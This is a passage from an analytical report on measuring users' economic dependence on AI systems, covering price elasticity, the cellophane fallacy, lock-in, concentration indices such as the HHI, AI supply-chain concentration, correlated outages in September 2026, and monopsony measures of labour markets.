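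So either the estimate is too low or the sellers are not trying to maximise today's profit. Lisk suggests that AI companies may be keeping prices down to attract users, collect data and become part of their customers' routines. Users may also take months to react to a price rise, in which case estimates based on daily or weekly changes would miss most of the losses a seller fears. Lisk's data cannot separate these explanations.

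OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they can reach hundreds of models through one connection and name a backup in case one fails. People who choose such a service probably care more than most about being able to switch. Switching would be harder for a hospital with a single long-term contract or a person with years of conversations in one chatbot. The data therefore probably understate lock-in across the wider market, which makes the low elasticities more striking.

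But a low elasticity can have a harmless cause. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that a few dollars' worth of AI output may save a programmer an hour. A company in that position might ignore a 10 per cent price rise because looking for an alternative would cost more than it saved, but leave promptly if the price went up tenfold. Measuring its response to small price changes would therefore overstate its dependence, although the same method understates the dependence of system A's insurers.

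### The cellophane fallacy

In 1956 the US Supreme Court ruled that the chemical company du Pont did not have a monopoly in cellophane, although it made about three quarters of the American supply. The Court reasoned that buyers would readily switch to other wrapping materials, and that du Pont had less than a fifth of the wider market that included those materials.

Economists objected that a monopolist raises its price until customers are about to leave. At that price even poor substitutes look attractive, so high elasticity may result from market power the seller has already used. The mistake of treating high elasticity as evidence that a seller lacks market power became known as the cellophane fallacy.

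Suppose system A has already raised the price it charges insurers nearly tenfold, to just under $10. Human handlers can now compete with A only because its price is so high. An analyst who finds that a tiny further increase would send 200 of A's 500 claims to people could take them for close substitutes and underestimate A's power.

The same thing can happen when a company worsens its service instead of raising its price. If a free chatbot already shows as many advertisements as its users will tolerate, a survey will find that many of them would leave if it added one more. That result would miss the power that let the company impose the existing ones.

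The usual remedy is to measure elasticity at the competitive price, which is hard to establish for AI systems. Some AI services sell below cost, and measuring elasticity at their current prices can lead to the opposite error, overstating users' dependence. Few users will consider a human at $10 while an AI system charges $0.60, so human work may not seem like a substitute. But if the system's true cost were $9, some users might switch to people when the subsidy ended.

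### Lock-in after adoption

A buyer may have many alternatives before choosing a supplier and few afterwards. This was the central issue in *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services*, a case the US Supreme Court decided in 1992. Kodak competed with other manufacturers to sell photocopiers. Independent firms repaired Kodak's machines until Kodak restricted their supply of spare parts. Kodak argued that it could not exploit the owners of its machines, because high repair costs would drive new buyers to other brands.

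The Court refused to assume this. Owners had already paid for expensive equipment and would lose much of its value by switching. New buyers might also struggle to estimate what repairs would cost over a machine's lifetime. Competition for new customers could therefore be strong while existing customers had little choice.

Kodak's argument has some merit. The need to attract new customers would protect existing ones well if a seller had to offer everyone the same terms and depended heavily on new business. Many AI companies are growing fast, which gives them a reason to treat existing users decently. That reason weakens as growth slows, or if they can offer new customers better terms than existing ones. An elasticity averaged across new and existing users will be too high for the longest-standing users, so analysts should estimate it separately by length of use.

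Retention records can help, but they are hard to interpret. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40 per cent of the people who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still active in the fifth month, a considerably higher share than among later users. The figure was similar for people who began using Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025. The researchers' explanation is that these early users had found a model that solved a problem for them and had built their systems around it. Such users may be locked in, or they may stay because they are satisfied. Some users of DeepSeek's models left and later came back, which suggests that they stayed by choice the second time.

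Switching AI companies partway through a long conversation adds a cost that is easy to measure, because companies usually charge much less for text that they have recently processed and kept in a cache. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, sent identical histories to a DeepSeek model that had them in its cache and to a Qwen model that did not. Qwen cost about 13 times as much for a history of 10,000 tokens and 26 times as much for one of 200,000.

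Lu and colleagues conclude that those ratios reflect the value of the cache, not a surcharge on people who switch. When neither Qwen nor DeepSeek had the history in its cache, Qwen was 44 to 47 per cent cheaper. At Qwen's list price, even the longest history would cost only about three cents to send. The delay may bother users more than the cost. Qwen took 70.6 seconds to begin answering after receiving the longest history, while DeepSeek took 1.5 seconds with its cache.

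For most organisations, the work of switching to a new AI system probably costs more than any listed charges. Staff have to rewrite instructions, reconnect other software and check the new system for unfamiliar mistakes. This work grows as a company uses its current system for more tasks, even if the price and the number of rivals stay the same.

### Captive users and economic dependence

An average elasticity can also hide users who cannot leave. Suppose one large insurer sends system A 100 claims a day and already has accounts with systems B and C. A's other customers together send it 500 claims a day and have no connection to any other system. When A raises its price by one per cent, the large insurer moves 30 claims and the others move none. The insurer's elasticity is 30 and the other customers' is 0, but the average across all 600 claims is 5.

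The captive insurers may still be protected from a price increase if A must charge everyone the same price, because raising it would risk losing the large insurer. They lose that protection if A can negotiate each contract separately. Even with uniform prices, A could give the captive insurers slower service or less help when something goes wrong.

Figures on how many models a company uses can mislead in much the same way. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model on Microsoft's Azure service rose from about 25 per cent to 50 per cent between mid-2023 and mid-2025. But most of those firms sent more than 90 per cent of their usage to a single model, which they take as a sign of experimentation. A firm that has tested a second model can presumably switch to it faster than one that has not, so concentrated usage alone does not show that a firm is locked in.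 However, nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so many of these firms may have been testing a second model from the same company.

Data on individual apps have a similar weakness. Fradkin found that popular coding apps such as Cline and Roo Code used a mixture of models. That mixture could arise because every programmer switches freely, or because different programmers are attached to different models.

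Some countries' competition laws address this problem through the concept of economic dependence. Under rules on dominant firms, authorities usually begin by defining a market and assessing how powerful a company is within it. Economic dependence concerns a particular pair of companies, and a supplier can be indispensable to one partner without dominating any market. The test in German law is whether the weaker company has sufficient and reasonable possibilities of switching to others. French authorities apply a similar concept and consider, among other things, how much of the company's turnover comes from the relationship and whether it could find an equivalent partner.

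In 2020 the French competition authority fined Apple, in part for abusing the economic dependence of its premium resellers. Shoppers could choose among many brands of phone and computer, but a shop built around Apple's products could not easily switch to another brand's.

This is close to Emerson's view that power exists only over somebody in particular. It also suggests that a list would describe the insurers' position better than an average elasticity of 5. For each insurer, an analyst could list the systems it could realistically move to, how long the move would take and what it would cost. The list would show at once that most of A's customers are captive.

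The legal concept has limits as a model for measurement. It mostly covers relations between businesses, so it offers little guidance on a person who relies on a chatbot. Authorities may also consider whether a company chose to become dependent on one partner. That choice is relevant to who should bear the loss, but it doesn't change the size of the loss.

### Measuring departures when quality or terms worsen

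Price is a poor test of dependence for services that are free or rarely change price. Users of language models also seem to respond strongly to quality. Demirer and colleagues found that the ten leading models of December 2025 accounted for about 60 per cent of usage on OpenRouter, although none of them had existed in February. An adaptation constructed here keeps the idea of residual demand but allows any of the terms to worsen:

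leaving share = tasks moved elsewhere within a set period / tasks before the change

The analyst has to state what became worse and by how much, for example two extra errors per 100 decisions, a doubling of the waiting time or a new right for the company to keep users' data. Leaving includes turning to people, switching to older software and not doing the task at all, and the analyst should report each separately. Unlike the Lerner index, the share of users who leave can be used for a free service.

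In the claims example, a wrong decision does $50 of harm, so each extra error per 100 claims costs the insurers $0.50 a claim. Suppose A's error rate rises while its price stays at $1, and the other systems and the human handlers remain as good as before. With one extra error per 100, the insurers move 100 claims to B and C, a leaving share of 17 per cent. The share is still 17 per cent at 17 extra errors. At 19, using A costs more than paying a person $10, so the insurers move another 200 claims and the share jumps to 50 per cent. Testing only one level of quality would not reveal this pattern, so it is better to test several, including some much worse than users are likely to meet.

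Demirer and colleagues also estimated how usage responds to speed. Among hosts of the same model, a one per cent longer wait for the first words of an answer was associated with 0.13 per cent less usage, compared with 1.11 per cent less for a one per cent higher price. OpenRouter's software makes many of the choices between hosts, so the figures may reflect its settings as much as users' patience.

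A company could get better evidence by slowing a system down for a random selection of consenting teams and recording which tasks they moved elsewhere. Outages are a harsher test that no one has to plan. Both are more informative than a survey, because people may think they have a substitute until they try to use it.

Errors are harder to test than delays because users may not notice them. If A begins to make more mistakes and no claims leave, the insurers may lack alternatives or may simply be unaware of the change. Telling half of them about it would help distinguish these explanations. If only the informed insurers leave, the others lacked information. This problem is likely worst where people have stopped doing the work themselves. An insurer with no experienced handlers left to check A's decisions might not notice 19 extra errors per 100 until policyholders began to complain, and its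 leaving share would be zero until then.

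## Concentration indices: how many independent suppliers there are

The economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) examined how Nazi Germany had gained so much influence over smaller countries to its south-east. It argued that a country can gain power over a trading partner by threatening to stop trading, and that the threat is serious if the partner would struggle to replace the trade or do without it. By 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for only one or two per cent of Germany's, so a break would have done severe damage to Bulgaria and little to Germany. This fits Emerson's rule that one side's power is the other side's dependence.

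To compare how heavily countries relied on a few trading partners, Hirschman squared each partner's percentage share of a country's trade, added the squares and took the square root. A country that sends 60, 30 and 10 per cent of its exports to three partners scores about 68 out of 100. In 1950 the economist Orris Herfindahl used the same sum without the square root to study the American steel industry. Antitrust agencies later adopted that version, now called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI.

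The HHI's closest relative began as a measure of dependence, but it covered only half of Hirschman's argument. It measures how a country's trade is spread across partners, but not how hard each partner would be to replace. Economists who study power through trade today try to estimate that difficulty directly.

### Concentration ratios and the HHI

A concentration ratio is the combined market share of the largest few suppliers. In the claims example, the one-firm ratio is 60 per cent, the two-firm ratio is 90 and the three-firm ratio is 100. The three-firm ratio would still be 100 if A, B and C each had a third of the claims, although the insurers would then depend much less on A.

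The HHI does distinguish between these cases. It is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = 60² + 30² + 10² = 3,600 + 900 + 100 = 4,600

Three equal systems would score 3,333 and a single system 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal suppliers that would have the same score, an interpretation that *Artificial Intelligence* credits to the economist Morris Adelman. By this measure, insurers in the claims industry have the equivalent of 2.2 equal suppliers.

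When two suppliers with shares a and b merge, the HHI rises by 2ab, since (a + b)² exceeds a² + b² by that amount. A merger of B and C would add 600 points. Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 guidelines, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The agencies presume that a merger will harm competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 and leaves either the HHI above 1,800 or the merged firm with more than 30 per cent of the market. The merging firms can try to rebut this presumption.

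### How Cournot's model links shares to markups

The HHI is precisely related to the Lerner index in a model that the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. In the model, each seller decides how much to supply, taking its rivals' amounts as given, and the price settles at the level where buyers will buy the total supplied.

Since rivals do not respond, their elasticity of supply in the dominant-firm formula is 0. A seller with share s, written as a fraction, therefore faces a residual demand elasticity of m/s, where m is the elasticity of demand in the whole market. By Lerner's rule, its index is

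L = s/m

To get the average for the industry, weight each seller's index by its share:

average L = Σ s × (s/m) = Σ s²/m = H/m

H is the HHI on a scale from 0 to 1, so 4,600 becomes 0.46. If m were 2, the Lerner indices of A, B and C would be 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and their weighted average would be 0.23, which is 0.46 divided by 2.

Because the HHI is divided by m, an HHI of 4,600 corresponds to an average Lerner index of 0.10 if m is 4.6, but 0.50 if m is 0.92. So for someone worried about dependence on AI, m is at least as important as the number of AI companies.

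In the actual claims example, m is 0, so the formula fails. Under Cournot's assumptions, A would handle fewer claims and let the price rise at least until people became competitive at $10. Calculating the market elasticity from A's share and Lerner index would wrongly give 3.

### Why a high index may not mean market power

Few economists would accept a high HHI as proof of market power. In 2019, as *Artificial Intelligence* recounts, Steven Berry, Martin Gaynor and Fiona Scott Morton objected to the revival of the discredited practice of inferring market power directly from concentration, and Carl Shapiro pointed out that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers.

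Shapiro's point holds even in Cournot's model. Suppose two sellers each have a marginal cost of $4, and buyers will take 10 − P units at a price of P dollars. Each seller supplies 2 units, the price is $6 and the HHI is 5,000. If one seller cuts its marginal cost to $1, it expands to 4 units and its rival shrinks to 1. The HHI rises to 6,800, but buyers are better off because the price falls to $5.

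The result also depends on how sellers compete. If two sellers of an identical product have plenty of capacity and compete by setting prices, they undercut each other until the price reaches marginal cost. The HHI is then 5,000 and the Lerner index is 0.

Measuring concentration also requires deciding where the market ends. Research by Rossi-Hansberg and co-authors, cited in the same paper, found that concentration in American product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. A shopper in one town can gain a second supermarket even as large chains gain market share nationally.

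People who defend the HHI usually present it as a screen to help agencies with hundreds of mergers to review decide which ones to investigate properly. Market shares are much easier to obtain than elasticities or marginal costs. Volker Nocke and Michael Whinston argued in *Concentration Thresholds for Horizontal Mergers* (2022) that the change in the HHI is a good guide to whether a merger will harm consumers through higher prices, and that its level can be ignored. Screening mergers is a narrower task than measuring dependence, but their argument suggests that the index is most useful for comparing a market before and after two suppliers become one, and AI suppliers can in effect become one without merging.

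### Concentration in the AI supply chain

*Artificial Intelligence* gives the most systematic HHI figures for AI, applying the index to each layer of inputs behind an AI system. The layers in the table below include high-bandwidth memory (which feeds data to AI chips), advanced packaging (which joins processors and memory into one unit), and lithography (which prints circuits on silicon).

| Layer | Suppliers counted | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
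|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | Companies | About 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | Companies | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Companies | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | Companies | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | Countries | About 9,800 | 1.0 |
| Leading-edge lithography | Companies | 10,000 | 1.0 |

The figures suggest that public debate has focused on the wrong end of the supply chain. Model use and cloud computing are both below the American threshold of 1,800, while several layers further up the chain are at or near the maximum. But the rows do not all measure the same thing, since the gallium score treats a whole country as one supplier. That makes sense if the worry is an export ban, but much less if it is high prices, because companies in the same country can compete with one another.

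The paper argues that price is the smaller worry for these inputs. If an input makes up 0.1 per cent of a chip's cost, a tenfold rise in its price would raise that cost by less than one per cent, but without the input the chip could not be made. A high HHI upstream is therefore mainly a warning about interrupted supply, which was also Hirschman's concern. Such an interruption need not be permanent. For every mineral with reported reserves, the paper found that reserves were less concentrated than refining, so other countries could in principle build their own refineries, given some years.

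Upstream concentration also gives power to AI companies' suppliers rather than to the companies themselves. The only maker of a machine that every chip factory needs has leverage over the firms that train and run AI models, and through them over AI systems. For an insurer that uses those systems, this concentration matters mostly because it could make them all scarce at once.

The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports concentration ratios for British finance, taken from surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. The top three providers of AI models made up 44 per cent of the providers that firms named in 2024, up from 18 per cent in 2022. The top three cloud providers had about three quarters of cloud usage. Three firms with 75 per cent between them add at least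 1,875 to the HHI, even if their shares are equal. By the American standard, then, cloud computing is highly concentrated in British finance but below the threshold in the chokepoints paper, perhaps only because the two sources define the market differently.

Shares of sales or usage don't show who supplies whom. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) documents those links. The researchers started with 36 developers of large AI models and searched Google, one month at a time from November 2022, for reports of each developer's partnerships, investments and other deals. They then used a language model to extract relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 documents, processing each document twice. After filtering, the map covers the period to October 2026 and has 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. The researchers checked 50 relationships by hand.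 They confirmed 45 in every detail, could not verify four because of problems such as missing web pages, and found one completed deal wrongly marked as proposed.

One HHI uses each organisation's share of all documented relationships between companies. On the 10,000-point scale, this index is 200 for the whole network, 360 for AI models and 540 for chips and computing. The strongest tenth of companies hold 80 per cent of the relationships.

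These scores are far below the 8,100 for chip packaging, mainly because they measure shares of relationships, which the chip packaging score does not. A company that announces a new partnership every week gets a large share, while one that makes an irreplaceable machine for a handful of customers gets a small one. Cen and colleagues expect that shares based on revenue would show more concentration, and warn that their coverage is best around the big model developers they started from. Their map is more useful for tracing who depends on whom than for its HHI.

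They also conclude that concentration is rising. It rose on two of their measures: the share held by the top tenth and the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when all companies are equal to 1 when one company has everything. But the equivalent number of equal companies also rose, which indicates less concentration.

Both trends can be real. Suppose two suppliers each have half the market, and eight newcomers then take 2 per cent each, leaving the original two with 42 per cent each. The Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.64, because the market now contains very unequal firms, while the HHI falls from 5,000 to 3,560. Buyers have more alternatives than before, so inequality among suppliers is a poor guide to dependence, and the HHI is a better one.

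The map relies on public documents, nearly all in English, so it omits confidential contracts and paywalled material. Some of these gaps matter more than the map's averages. For example, it may not show that two AI companies have undisclosed leases in the same data centre, which their customers would want to know.

### Copies, models, developers and hosts

Every index so far assumes that the analyst knows what counts as one supplier. This is usually clear for bakeries but harder to tell for AI systems, because one system can run as thousands of identical copies on computers owned by another company, which may sell a rival system.

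Suppose three systems, A, B and C, handle 1,000 claims, and each copy of a system handles one claim a day. The systems use three different models, but one company developed both B and C, and all three run on the same cloud host. The same claims give four different concentration scores, depending on whether copies, models, developers or hosts are counted as the suppliers.

| What counts as one supplier | HHI | An event that could stop one supplier |
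|---|---|---|
| A copy | 10 | A machine breaks |
| A model | 4,600 | An update introduces a serious fault |
| A developer | 5,200 | A company goes bankrupt or a court bans its products |
| A cloud host | 10,000 | A power failure shuts the host down |

Which of these HHIs to use depends on the threat being considered. The sixteen hosts that Nagle and Yue counted for DeepSeek-V3 protect its users well against a failed data centre or a host that overcharges, but give no protection against a flaw in the model itself, because every host would be serving the same model.

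Real arrangements are more complicated than the example. Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would use all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX's division SpaceXAI develops Grok, which competes with Claude. A customer who keeps Grok as a backup for Claude has two developers, but both services may rely partly on SpaceX's data centres. Anthropic also has capacity agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft and runs Claude on three kinds of chip, so losing one data centre would not necessarily stop Claude altogether.

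Some of the links that Cen and colleagues collected are less obvious. IBM rents models from OpenAI when a client's application needs a larger one, and ByteDance has accessed OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. A firm that buys from IBM and keeps OpenAI as a backup may depend on OpenAI for both without realizing it.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed for some of their users on the same morning. Outages of one service are common, but it is unusual for all three to go down at once, as Walker (2026) noted during the outage in *Widespread AI outage underway*. Anthropic reported errors across several Claude models from about 13:23 UTC, and Grok's status pages showed failures from 13:30, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. A routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex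 from about 14:43 until OpenAI applied a fix at about 15:17. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) records that the Claude disruption ended at 16:16 and that some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. By the companies' own times, the three disruptions overlapped for at least half an hour.

Nobody has confirmed a common cause. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue without naming any outside provider. SpaceXAI said its computing centre in Memphis had failed and apologised to its unnamed "impacted compute partners". Anthropic has a contract for Colossus 1, which is also in Memphis, so a link to the Claude outage is plausible, but neither company has said there was one. OpenAI's routing error sounds like a separate fault. According to CircleID, the public status pages of Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services showed no major incident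 at the time. Some users also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google did not acknowledge any.

If each of the three services were impaired 1% of the time, at random, all three would be impaired together by coincidence for only about half a minute a year. But outages do not happen at random. They may cluster on weekday mornings in America, when traffic is heavy and engineers are making changes. Users who lose one service may also rush to another and overload it, so two companies that share no equipment could still fail together.

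Whether the outages shared a cause made no difference to people trying to work that morning. Duke University's IT department posted a notice about OpenAI's services (Duke University's *AI*, 2026) and soon added that Claude was having problems too. CircleID points out that separate failures within a few hours can hurt an organisation about as much as a shared one if its only fallback is another outside AI provider. The cause does matter for forecasting, because a coincidence will probably not recur for years, whereas two services in one data centre will fail together whenever the data centre does.

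### Weighting shares by joint failure

An ordinary HHI treats A, B and C as separate whether or not they tend to fail on the same days. The following index is constructed here to take joint failure into account, and is not an established measure:

joint-failure index = Σ sᵢ × sⱼ × wᵢⱼ

The sum covers every ordered pair of suppliers, including each supplier paired with itself. The shares s are percentages. The weight wᵢⱼ is the fraction of supplier i's failures during which j is also down, so it is 1 when a supplier is paired with itself. If no two suppliers ever fail together, all the other weights are 0 and the index equals the HHI. Ecologists use a similar calculation to measure a forest's diversity, weighting pairs of species by how alike they are.

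The index divided by 100 is the average percentage of all claims that would be interrupted if the system handling a randomly chosen claim failed. This is 46 per cent if the systems fail independently. There is a 60 per cent chance that A handles the chosen claim, and its failure would interrupt 60 per cent of all claims. The same calculation applies to B and C, using their own shares.

| Which systems fail together | Joint-failure index | Equivalent number of equal, independent suppliers |
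|---|---|---|
| None | 4,600 | 2.2 |
| B and C, always | 5,200 | 1.9 |
| A and B, half the time | 6,400 | 1.6 |
| A and B, always | 8,200 | 1.2 |
| All three, always | 10,000 | 1.0 |

Two systems that always fail together raise the index by as much as a merger between them would. Companies have to give notice of a merger, but they don't have to notify anybody of a shared weakness. The increase is 600 points for B and C but 3,600 for A and B, so an insurer should worry far more about what A and B, the two largest systems, have in common.

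The weights would be hard to estimate because simultaneous failures are rare, and one morning in September is not enough to estimate how often Claude will be down when ChatGPT is. An analyst could start from what the suppliers share, such as a data centre or a piece of software, and adjust the weights as data on outages accumulate. Partial failures would complicate the estimate further, since many requests still went through on 3 September.

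The weights also differ by kind of failure. Two systems on separate clouds may never go offline together but still wrongly refuse the same claims, because their developers trained them on similar data. The Financial Stability Board worries about a similar problem in financial markets, where similar models could lead many institutions to make the same trade at once. It proposes tracking how many institutions use each popular pre-trained model. It would be sensible for the insurers to compute separate indices for outages and errors, and not to average them.

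### Important tasks and unused substitutes

No version of the index measures what happens to the interrupted claims. If A and B fail together, 900 claims must be handled elsewhere. System C has room for 50 and people can take 200, which leaves 650 unhandled. If the human handlers have retired, 850 go unhandled. If people could take 850, every claim would be handled. The joint-failure index is 8,200 in all three cases, because people handle no claims on an ordinary day and so add nothing to it. Buyers' dependence is determined by the suppliers they could use if they had to, but the HHI includes only those they use now.

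Spare capacity can make the more concentrated of two markets less vulnerable to losing a system. A market of ten systems that handle 100 claims each has an HHI of 1,000, which looks competitive. But if all ten are full, losing any one leaves 100 claims with no AI system to take them. A market of two systems that handle 500 claims each has an HHI of 5,000, but if each can handle 1,000 in total, either can fail for a day with little disruption because the other can take its claims.

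The index also does not measure how much a task matters. The insurers' score would be the same if an unhandled claim did 50 cents of harm instead of $50. When outside companies had set up AI uses for firms in the British surveys, the firms rated only about 16 per cent of those uses as highly material. Heavy concentration among the suppliers of the rest might be only an inconvenience.

The Financial Stability Board addresses these omissions by using separate measures for criticality, concentration and substitutability. An AI service is highly critical if its failure could seriously impair an institution's main operations or its ability to meet its legal obligations. A regulator could judge this from registers of critical services. For concentration, the Board suggests market shares and the number of critical services that depend on one provider or on several closely connected ones, so it too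 treats linked suppliers as a group. Its indicators of substitutability include the number of competitive providers, the relative cost and performance of their services, and the estimated time and cost of switching. It also suggests counting the systemically important institutions that use outside AI services for critical operations.

Regulators have made uneven progress on this list. The Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Many authorities asked firms about their outside AI suppliers, and several looked at which suppliers firms used most. The Board found little evidence that authorities were examining in depth whether firms could replace those suppliers.

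That is understandable, because a regulator can add up market shares from a short questionnaire, while substitutability depends on things that firms may not know until they try to switch. Public rankings of models by price and performance are the easiest to collect of the Board's indicators of substitutability, but they would not be enough to establish it. B and C might look like perfect replacements for A in such a ranking, even though together they have room for only 100 of A's 600 claims.

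## Monopsony measures: people as sellers to AI-run buyers

People can depend on a buyer as well as on a supplier. Someone who sells their work to the only employer in town has as little choice as someone who buys bread from the only bakery. Monopsony is market power held by a buyer, and economists have mostly studied it among employers.

Monopsony measures could show how much people depend on an AI system that hires them or sets their pay. The same reasoning also applies to how much AI-run production depends on people. If such production depends on people less and less, they lose bargaining power, even if no AI system ever employs them.

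### Why employers with many competitors have power over wages

Joan Robinson argued in 1933 that an employer can have power over wages even when it has many competitors. *Monopsony in Labor Markets* (Sokolova and Sorensen, 2020) summarises her reasons. Other jobs may be too far away, workers may like their employer for reasons besides pay, and they may not know what else is available. Yet for most of the twentieth century, labour economists treated monopsony as a rarity found in company towns.

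Alan Manning's book *Monopsony in Motion* (2003) revived the idea with a model in which finding a job takes time. An employer that cuts wages by one per cent loses workers a little faster and recruits them a little more slowly, rather than losing its whole workforce. Manning also gave researchers a practical way to estimate how strong these responses are. By the time of his review *Monopsony in labor markets* (2021), there was plenty of evidence that employers have considerable monopsony power.

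The central formula mirrors Lerner's. Suppose an employer pays everyone the same wage, w, and buys L hours of work. To attract one more hour, it has to raise the wage slightly, and the higher wage applies to all the hours it was buying already. If dw/dL is the rise in the wage that goes with one more hour, that hour costs the employer

w + L × dw/dL

Profit is greatest where this cost equals the marginal revenue product, or MRP, which is what the last hour of work adds to revenue:

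MRP = w + L × dw/dL

Subtracting w from both sides and dividing by w gives

(MRP − w)/w = (L/w) × dw/dL = 1/η

The left side is the markdown. On the right, η is the elasticity of labour supply to the firm, the percentage increase in the hours workers offer the firm when it raises pay by one per cent.

If the last hour of work adds $25 to revenue and the wage is $20, the markdown is 5/20, or 0.25, and the elasticity is 4. Suppose the employer buys 100 hours at $20, then raises the wage to $20.20 and attracts 4 more hours. Its wage bill rises from $2,000 to $2,100.80, or about $25 for each extra hour. Buying more hours would therefore not increase its profit, even though each hour brings in $5 more than the worker receives. The economist Arthur Pigou called this gap the "rate of exploitation", according to *Monopsony in American Labor Markets*.

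Unlike the Lerner index, the markdown as a share of the wage has no upper limit. If a worker who adds $25 an hour earned only $5, the markdown would be 4. Economists report the markdown in several ways. If the same worker earned $20, the $5 gap would be 25 per cent of the wage but 20 per cent of the marginal product, and some studies would instead report the ratio of marginal product to wage, 1.25. The figures that follow are all shares of the wage.

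### Estimates of employers' power

Sokolova and Sorensen collected 1,320 estimates of the labour supply elasticity from 53 studies. Most come from payroll records that show how much sooner people leave jobs that pay less. Researchers usually double that response because they follow Manning in assuming that higher pay attracts recruits as strongly as it keeps existing staff. Other studies use a change in pay that had an outside cause, such as the premiums that Norway paid to teachers in schools with staff shortages. A smaller group measures how wages respond when an employer's need for staff changes, for example when a new regulation forced hospitals to employ more nurses.

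The median estimate is about 1.4 when researchers measure how workers respond to pay, but about 14 when they work backwards from wages. Sokolova and Sorensen suggest that the first method may measure how much power employers hold, and the second how much of it they use. Minimum wages, union contracts and ideas of fairness can stop an employer from paying as little as it could. System A likewise used little of its power when it charged $1 a claim.

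The published estimates are also a biased sample. A negative elasticity would mean that workers prefer lower pay, so researchers who find one tend to suspect a mistake. Sokolova and Sorensen calculate that negative results are over 20 times less likely to be reported than clearly positive ones. Leaving out negative results raises the average elasticity, which makes employers look weaker than they are. After correcting for this and favouring recent, large and well-regarded studies, they estimate elasticities between 5.7 and 7.2. The uncertainty is considerable. The 95 per cent interval for one of these figures runs from 1.75 to 12.51, which corresponds to a markdown between 0.08 and 0.57.

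A different approach estimates the markdown itself from a factory's accounts. If one per cent more labour would raise revenue by 0.3 per cent, but wages make up 20 per cent of revenue, the marginal product must be 1.5 times the wage. *Monopsony in the US Labor Market* (Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein, 2022) estimated this ratio for American manufacturing plants and found an average of 1.53, so a worker earned about 65 cents of the last dollar they generated. *Monopsony in the U.S. labor market*, a plain-language account of the same research, adds that employers had power in every branch of manufacturing, to widely varying degrees.

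| Source of the estimate | Elasticity of labour supply | Markdown as a share of the wage |
|---|---|---|
| Median from workers' responses (Sokolova and Sorensen) | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| Median from working backwards (Sokolova and Sorensen) | 14 | 0.07 |
| Best-practice estimates (Sokolova and Sorensen) | 5.7 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.17 |
| US manufacturing plants (Yeh and colleagues) | 1.9 | 0.53 |

Estimates from accounts depend heavily on the statistical model of production. Yeh and colleagues found that markdowns fell from the late 1970s to the early 2000s and then rose sharply. Kirov and Traina (2023), in *Labor Market Power and Technological Change in US Manufacturing*, also used census data on manufacturing but found that the ratio of marginal product to wage rose from 1 to 2 between 1972 and 2014. They attribute the rise to productivity growing faster than pay, rather than to stagnant wages, especially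 at plants that had adopted more information technology. A markdown can therefore rise because a machine has made workers more productive, even if their other job offers are no worse.

Kirov and Traina also found that growth in markdowns was not correlated with growth in the concentration of local employers. This is a problem for using concentration as a shortcut, as antitrust agencies do with the HHI. Concentration does seem to matter for workers who have few other occupations to turn to. Schubert, Stansbury and Taska (2024), in *Employer Concentration and Outside Options*, isolated its effect by using changes in large firms' national hiring, which have little to do with conditions in any one town. When concentration rose from a typical level to one that only 5 per cent of workers see exceeded, wages fell by about 10 per cent for workers who rarely change occupation, such as nurses and security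 guards, but by only 3 per cent for those who often do, such as bank tellers. Workers with the same number of local employers can therefore depend on them to quite different degrees.

### The outside options index

Most of these measures describe an employer or a market, but Caldwell and Danieli (2022), in *Outside Options in the Labor Market*, constructed one for each worker. They could not observe the jobs a person might have taken, so they inferred each worker's options from the jobs and locations of similar people. A worker probably has more alternatives if people with the same training, education, age and home district hold many kinds of job in many places than if nearly all of them do one kind of job in one town.

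The outside options index (OOI) adds up over all types of job, z:

OOI = −Σ f(z) × log(f(z)/g(z))

Here f(z) is the share of similar workers who hold jobs of type z, and g(z) is the share of jobs that are of that type. Suppose an economy has four equally common types of job. Workers spread evenly over the four types have an index of 0, the highest possible. Those split evenly between two types have an index of log(1/2), or −0.69, and those in only one type have an index of −1.39.

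Real jobs differ in too many ways to sort into four types, so Caldwell and Danieli used a statistical model. They combined German records of who worked where with random pairings of workers and jobs, and trained the model to distinguish the real matches from the random ones. The model then estimated how likely each worker was to hold each job, given features such as its tasks, the size of the workplace and its distance from the worker's home. The average index was −4.82, equivalent to a realistic chance at 0.8 per cent of all jobs. A worker one standard deviation above the average had access to about 2.1 per cent, and a worker one standard deviation below had access to about 0.3 per cent.

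The index uses no wage data, so it can be tested against wages. Caldwell and Danieli compared people in the same industry who lived near different mixes of other industries. When the other industries near someone grew nationally between 2004 and 2014, that person gained options for reasons unrelated to their own work. Having 10 per cent more options raised wages by about 1.7 per cent. They also estimate that men had about 34 per cent more options than comparable women, mainly because women took jobs closer to home. In the published version, they attribute 20 per cent of the gender gap in German earnings to differences in options.

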